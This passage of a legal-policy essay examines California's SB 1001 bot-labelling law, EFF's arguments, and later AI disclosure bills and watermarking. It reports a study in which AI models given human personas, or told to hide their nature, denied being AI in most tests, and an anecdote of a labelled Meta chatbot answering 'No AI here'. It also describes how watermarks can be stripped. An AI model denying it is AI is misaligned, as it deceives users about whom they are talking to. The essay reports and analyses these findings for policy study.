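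The fourth imaginary account supports this strong criticism, as do the Russian accounts of 2016, many of which were not bots. But Consumers Union offered no wording of its own and conceded that it was unclear how to separate a fraudster's tools from the scheduling software that ordinary users rely on. The April definition shows that a rule against fake accounts can easily cover a comedian's account too.

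Consumers Union also complained that the bill had no explicit enforcement mechanism and put no pressure on platforms. It thought social media companies had little reason to remove fake accounts voluntarily, because investors value the companies by their user numbers and engagement. EFF had celebrated the lack of platform duties as a protection for speakers.

Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, made the same complaint in WIRED when the law took effect, writing in *A New Law Makes Bots Identify Themselves* that "the platform itself is off the hook." Her criticism was not entirely independent of Consumers Union's, which had taken its example of the 100 accounts from an earlier article she co-wrote. EFF's objections to the 72-hour clause do not rule out every platform duty. A duty to investigate with no fixed deadline and a right of reply, as Assembly staff had proposed, would have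 addressed some of DiResta's criticism with less risk to speakers.

### Whether the election rule is constitutional

Legislators may have solved one constitutional problem and created another by narrowing the bill. The May version applied to bots regardless of what they said, so Assembly staff thought it looked content-neutral. The final law applies only to messages connected with sales or elections, and Weaver accepted that this makes it hard to call neutral. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review written after the law took effect, treats the election provision as the weak point because it covers political speech.

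The comment still predicts that the law would survive a court challenge. California could argue that the law regulates a method of speaking, because an operator who discloses a bot may use it to express any opinion. Like Weaver, the comment relies on the Supreme Court's acceptance of election disclosure rules, and adds that a bot label reveals less than a donor's name does. If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the intent requirement would help show that the law was narrow.

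The comment is less convincing on compelled speech because it misdescribes *Riley*. North Carolina's rule in that case was about the share of the money that went to charities, a plain fact much closer to "is a bot". The comment distinguishes the case by saying it was about naming donors, which would be more intrusive than a bot label. EFF's compelled-speech argument is therefore stronger than the comment allows, though the ban on deception makes SB 1001 look more like a fraud law than North Carolina's rule did.

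To avoid the problem, *I Smell a Bot* proposes dropping elections from the law and extending the commercial half to cover web traffic. Many people who spread false political stories do it for advertising money, and under the present law they can say they wanted clicks rather than votes. The change would close that loophole, but it would not cover people who run bots for purely political reasons, including the Russian operators who prompted much of the concern.

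### In force since July 2019

*I Am Robot* (2019), a client note from the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the act itself gives private parties no right to sue, but that the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's unfair competition law. That law also lets people who have lost money sue, which might help a deceived customer but would hardly help a deceived voter.

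The Legislature seems to have expected few cases. Assembly fiscal staff estimated that investigation and prosecution would cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Daily Beast's *In California, It's Now Illegal for Some Bots to Pretend to Be* pointed out that many offenders live beyond the reach of California's Attorney General.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an enforcement action or court ruling under SB 1001. Private warnings and abandoned investigations would probably not be public, and some operators may have added labels because of the law. The Assembly privacy committee's staff evidently saw a gap in the law, because in 2025 they proposed using AB 410, a bill to widen it, to add "an express enforcement mechanism." The bill stalled that August.

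The constitutional questions therefore remain open. The closest pending case concerns a different California law, which requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. According to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*, a district court denied the AI company xAI's request to block that law, and California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold that decision. A ruling could affect how courts view compelled disclosure about AI, but it would not settle the harder question of election speech.

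Technology has meanwhile made the deception easier. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge et al., 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether AI models disclose that they are AI when a user asks. It put 20 versions of the question to six models under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, for 7,000 tests per model. When the instructions described an ordinary helpful assistant, most models disclosed almost every time. When the instructions gave the model a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50 percent for most models. When the instructions also forbade the model to disclose that it was AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5 percent of text tests.

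The researchers then added a line telling the models always to disclose when asked, but disclosure under the hostile instructions still stayed below 25 percent. They tested only single exchanges in English. The models, which included GPT-4o, are well behind the leading systems of late 2026, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

Even a model that always answered truthfully might not satisfy SB 1001, because the operator's disclosure has to be designed to inform people, including those who don't ask. An instruction never to admit to being AI would be good evidence of intent to mislead, if a prosecutor could obtain it. The law is harder to apply to the persona results, because a shop might give its sales bot a name and a personality without meaning to deceive anyone, and the bot might then tell a customer that it was human. SB 1001 would probably not apply in that case, since it prohibits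 only intentional deception.

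## EFF's positions on later AI disclosure laws, 2019 to 2026

EFF attorney Jamie Williams had already raised concerns about SB 1001's intent wording in August 2019, seven weeks after the law took effect, in *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Williams had co-written EFF's post claiming victory the year before, and she still thought the law might be a good template for other places. But she wanted the text to make clear whether it had one intent requirement or two, because if there is only one, a bot's fake identity might be enough deception to meet it.

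### Williams's three demands

Williams concluded from the California episode that a bot-labelling law should carefully define the technology it covers and specify the contexts in which it applies. She also argued that it should not force platforms to create systems that people will abuse to censor others, as she thought the 72-hour clause would have done.

Senator Dianne Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019, a federal bill, did not meet the first demand. It would have made social media companies require their users to disclose any automated program "intended to impersonate or replicate human activity online". The FTC would have had a year to define that phrase broadly enough to cover future technology, but would not have had to keep the definition narrow. Williams thought the phrase covered vacation auto-replies, scheduled tweets and the voice-to-text programs that some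 disabled people use to write. The FTC might well have excluded vacation replies, since nobody sets one up to impersonate a human. But "replicate human activity" is much looser, and people who dictate their posts would not have known whether they were covered until the FTC defined the phrase.

She also had a better argument for comparing a label to a ban than EFF gave in its 2018 letters. Many social networks prohibit bot accounts in their terms of service, so a mandatory label could get an account deleted. The argument does not apply to Twitter, which allowed bots.

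SB 1001 met her demands because it applied only to bots used to influence sales or votes, excluded accounts run mostly by a person, and did not require platforms to enforce anything. She repeated EFF's mistaken claim that the law applied only to large platforms. New Jersey legislators were already considering a bill based largely on SB 1001.

Williams did not expect labels to stop people determined to deceive. Foreign operators beyond the reach of American courts would ignore the law, people can spread hoaxes without bots, and the law would not help platforms find malicious bots faster. She thought it might influence businesses and campaigns that want to obey the law, but she did not want courts to relax First Amendment standards to allow broader laws, and she accepted that some bots would go unlabelled as a result.

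Williams put more hope in other measures, including privacy law, competition between platforms, and rules requiring platforms to tell users how their personalisation algorithms work. The last of these is also a disclosure mandate. She also wrote that nobody should use the First Amendment to hide the policy choices built into AI systems that affect people's lives.

### Generative AI and watermarks

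In a 2023 post, EFF suggested seven questions for policymakers to ask about any proposal to regulate generative AI, which produces text, images or speech on request. Several resemble Williams's demands. EFF wanted laws to address harmful uses rather than the technology itself, which is her point about contexts, and it wanted lawmakers to check first whether existing laws on fraud and defamation were enough. It also asked whether the harm was documented, whether small developers could bear the burden, and whether the law would work. Another question, whether a law could adapt to new technology, fits less well with her essay, because Feinstein's open-ended definition was meant to allow that.

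EFF did not mention SB 1001 in this post or in its main posts on watermarks, police reports, chatbot age checks and copyright, although its reasoning in them is similar to its reasoning on SB 1001.

EFF used a watermark requirement as its example of a disclosure rule that would probably fail. A watermark is a pattern that an AI company hides in its model's output so that software can recognise it later. EFF illustrated this with two green squares that look identical to a person but differ by one bit. A program can hide a pattern in such bits across an image, but anyone who knows the method can remove it by setting them all to zero, without visibly changing the picture. A model can watermark text by using certain words slightly more often than it otherwise would, but a second AI can remove the pattern by rewording the passage.

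Making the detection software public would also let a forger keep editing until the software finds no watermark, but keeping it secret would mean people have to send private messages to the AI company to check them. EFF added that governments running disinformation campaigns could build their own models without watermarks. It thought having cameras cryptographically sign real photographs was more workable, because publishers have a reason to keep the signatures, although most cameras will never produce them.

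Some AI companies have adopted watermarks despite EFF's objections. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Anthropic watermarks Claude's text, Google does something similar in Gemini, and OpenAI is testing the idea. European Union rules that took effect in the summer of 2026 require companies to mark AI-generated content and deepfakes on matters of public interest, unless a human has genuinely reviewed the content. EFF's argument was about people who want to remove the mark, so these developments don't refute it. EFF had acknowledged that watermarks could help when nobody means to deceive, which is the case for much AI output.

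### AB 410 and a label for every chatbot

In 2025 and 2026, EFF commented on five bills that would have made someone disclose something about AI.

| Bill | Who would tell whom | What they would disclose | EFF's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 410 (California) | Anyone using a bot that could pass for human, to the people it talks to | That it is a bot, at the start and whenever someone asks | Letter of concern |
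| SB 243 (California), March 2025 version | Companion chatbot operators, to users | That the chatbot is not human, and that it may not suit some minors | Opposed |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Chatbot companies, to users | That they are talking to a chatbot | Opposed because of age checks |
| SB 524 (California) | Police, to readers of their reports | That AI helped write the report | Supported |
| AB 412 (California) | AI developers, to copyright holders | Which copyrighted works they used in training | Opposed |

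AB 410, by Assemblymember Lori Wilson, would have removed the limits that EFF had praised in SB 1001. The law would have applied whether or not a bot was selling something or seeking votes, and whether or not its operator meant to deceive anyone. EFF wrote to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that a rule for all chatbots, instead of only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and violated the First Amendment. As in 2018, it described some chatbots as human speech "processed through a computer program", and it added that humans also code the more sophisticated ones. The committee did not list EFF as an opponent.

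The committee's staff had shared several of EFF's concerns in 2018 but now called both of its points "debatable". They distinguished a scripted bot, which can only deliver its programmer's message, from a language model, which infers its own rules from huge amounts of text. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 opinion on social media moderation, that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system acts more independently. If no human chose a chatbot's words, a rule about those words may not restrict any human's speech.

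That is a good answer to EFF's point about code, but it does not resolve the compelled speech objection. AB 410 would have made a person or company add a sentence to the conversation, no matter who or what produced the rest of it, and people and companies have First Amendment rights. Staff replied that courts "routinely" uphold disclosure requirements, quoting a 2018 appeals court decision about whether charities had to give New York officials their donors' names. But in 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's version of that requirement. Staff also conceded that some people might shape a bot's output so closely to their own message that the bill would affect their speech.

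Wilson's amendments moved the bill partway toward EFF's position. They exempted bots that operate under human oversight and bots that no reasonable person would mistake for a human. The amended bill also covered only generative AI, so a poetry bot running on ordinary code would not have needed a label, though one built on a language model probably would have.

Oakland Privacy, a local civil liberties group, gave the most direct defence of SB 1001's limits. It told the committee that the law was right to require disclosure only when bots were used to deceive people for money or votes, though it was open to covering other kinds of deception. It thought whistleblowers might one day use bots to stay anonymous. One of its members had built a Twitter bot that announced when Bay Area councils had surveillance technology on their agendas. AB 410 would hardly have affected that bot, which was openly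 a bot.

The bill passed the Assembly 77–2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025). By July, Senate Judiciary Committee staff knew of no opposition, and Microsoft supported the bill. A Senate committee held it on 29 August.

### The case for broader disclosure

In 2018 EFF proposed asking why it matters that a bot is speaking. Supporters of AB 410 had a better answer than Hertzberg did, because chatbots can now hold a convincing conversation, which can do harm even when no sale or vote is involved. The California State Association of Psychiatrists told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that undisclosed bots offering psychiatric support could misinform patients, worsen their conditions and keep them from real care. Committee staff warned that people who mistake a lifelike voice for a human, perhaps someone they know, may give away passwords or financial details.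 SB 1001 would not cover a free counselling bot that posed as a human, even if it did serious harm.

Supporters of AB 410 also thought SB 1001 relied too heavily on intent. AB 410 would have required bots to answer truthfully when asked if they were bots, whatever the operator intended. Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted a WIRED article about Meta's celebrity chatbots, which had an AI label under their names. One of them, a chef called Max, contradicted its label by replying "No AI here" when WIRED asked if it was an AI.

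Most businesses could have complied easily. A bot's first message can include the notice, and Assembly staff noted that Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama already disclosed before use that they were AI. The rule seems unlikely to have suppressed any speech on an ordinary customer service line. EFF's objection is much more persuasive for art, satire and research, and legislators could have written exemptions for those.

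The supporters' case is weaker on fraud. Assembly staff accepted that criminals would probably not label their bots, but hoped people would learn to be careful from seeing labels on legitimate bots. Labels could also make people less careful, if they come to assume that anything unlabelled is human. As AI gets better at passing for human, a labelling law becomes harder to enforce, so the risk to anonymous speakers that Lamo and Calo described has grown along with the need for disclosure.

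### Companion chatbots and age checks

The case for disclosure is strongest where people confide in a chatbot. California passed a separate law, SB 243, on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. An early version of the bill required users to be told that the chatbot was not human, both at the start of each conversation and at least every three hours after that.

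EFF appears among the opponents in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243* (2025), but the passages quoted from its letter do not object to this notice. They are about three other provisions:

- a ban on encouraging users to engage more, which EFF thought too broad for adults when the scale of chatbot addiction was unclear;
- a required protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which EFF found too vague;
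- a warning that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors".

EFF argued that the warning assumed every such chatbot was risky for minors, when the risk depends on how developers program and train it. The notice that a chatbot is not human states a fact about the product, whereas the warning is a judgment that a company may reasonably dispute, and courts are warier of making companies repeat such judgments. Trade groups including TechNet, rather than EFF, called the notice unnecessary, at least for general-purpose models such as ChatGPT.

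In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) no longer listed EFF as an opponent, even though the bill still contained all three provisions. The committee gave no reason. The trade groups told the same committee that SB 1001 already required bots to disclose their identity, which overstates what that law does. Staff replied that SB 243 was mainly about emotional dependence, not deception. They cited a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after telling it to act like a neglectful boyfriend. A disclosure notice would not have told her anything new, because she already knew she was talking to a bot.

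Legislators later narrowed the duty. The September text of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) required operators to disclose that a chatbot was artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and to disclose this to any user they knew was a minor. The enacted law also requires operators to periodically remind known minors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026). Because the rules for minors depend on what the operator knows, they can protect some children without making everyone prove their age.

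Senator Josh Hawley and four colleagues proposed the federal GUARD Act, which would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age and bar minors from AI companions. The bill would also require a notice every 30 minutes that the user is talking to a chatbot, according to the Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights*. EFF did not discuss that notice when it opposed the original bill. It objected that users would have to hand over a government ID, credit record or biometric data before talking to a chatbot, which would make it possible to link every conversation to a real name. It also pointed out that the bill offered no appeal to people whose age a system got wrong.

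These are EFF's 2018 arguments about anonymity and false accusations, and they are much stronger against the GUARD Act. SB 1001 never required identity checks, so EFF could only predict that platforms would demand them, but the GUARD Act explicitly required age verification. It also set fines of up to $100,000 per violation, which gave companies a clear reason to shut out anyone they were unsure about. The 72-hour clause had no comparable penalty for leaving an account up.

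After criticism, senators narrowed the bill to AI companions and allowed more ways to verify age. EFF called this an improvement but remained opposed, because the checks still depended on financial records or other links to a person's real identity, and the maximum fine had risen to $250,000. EFF also thought the new definition might cover a customer service bot that responds sympathetically to an angry customer. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, as Duball reported in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. In August 2026, EFF (2026) wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee that age verification harms all users' privacy. The letter also cited newer bills on children and AI by Senators Ed Markey and Ted Cruz.

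### Police reports and training data

EFF supported disclosure when the duty fell on the police, as in SB 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. The law covers reports that officers write with AI, for example from body camera audio. Every page must name the AI program and state that "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence", according to LCW's *SB 524* (2025). Departments must also keep the AI's first draft.

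EFF wanted defence lawyers, judges and police supervisors to be able to see which parts of a report the officer wrote. They could see this by comparing the draft with the final report, but not from the label alone. Draft One, the most popular AI report-writing product, keeps no record of who wrote what, so EFF expected departments to save the drafts themselves, stop using the product or press its maker, Axon, to change it. EFF called the law a good first step and thought the state might eventually need to ban AI-written reports.

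EFF holds governments to a different standard. In its 2025 comments on the federal AI Action Plan, EFF asked for transparency when agencies buy software that makes decisions about people, but for narrow rules on generative AI. In *Smart AI Policy* (2026), EFF argued that governments have a duty to make explainable decisions and should never use AI to help decide whom to arrest or deport. This is consistent with its view of the First Amendment, which protects people from the government. A police department has no right to hide how it wrote a report that may send someone to prison, even though a poet can claim a right not to label a poem.

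EFF's record on disclosure by companies is more mixed. Williams had wanted platforms to explain their algorithms, but EFF opposed AB 412, which would have made AI developers document the copyrighted works they trained on. In a letter of 1 June 2026, EFF (2026) said compliance was impossible because nobody can search the Copyright Office's records automatically, and a single website may hold millions of posts with no reliable information about who owns them. It also argued that federal law probably overrode the bill, and that copyright owners did not need it because they had already helped bring more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies. The letter did not make a First Amendment argument.

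EFF also warned that independent developers and non-profits, unlike large companies, could not hire lawyers and compliance staff, and that some would give up. Most of EFF's objections to disclosure laws reflect this concern for people with few resources, which explains them better than a simple division between companies and individuals. EFF even welcomed an amendment to AB 412 that exempted universities and governments, so it does not always want governments to disclose more than everyone else.

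The argument that compliance was impossible is strong against a requirement to list every copyrighted work, but weaker against other kinds of disclosure. By late June the bill also required developers to provide a process for copyright holders to find out whether a model had used their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026). Because copyright holders know which works they own, a process that starts with their requests could spare developers some of the searching. A Senate committee held the bill on 13 August, according to GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026).
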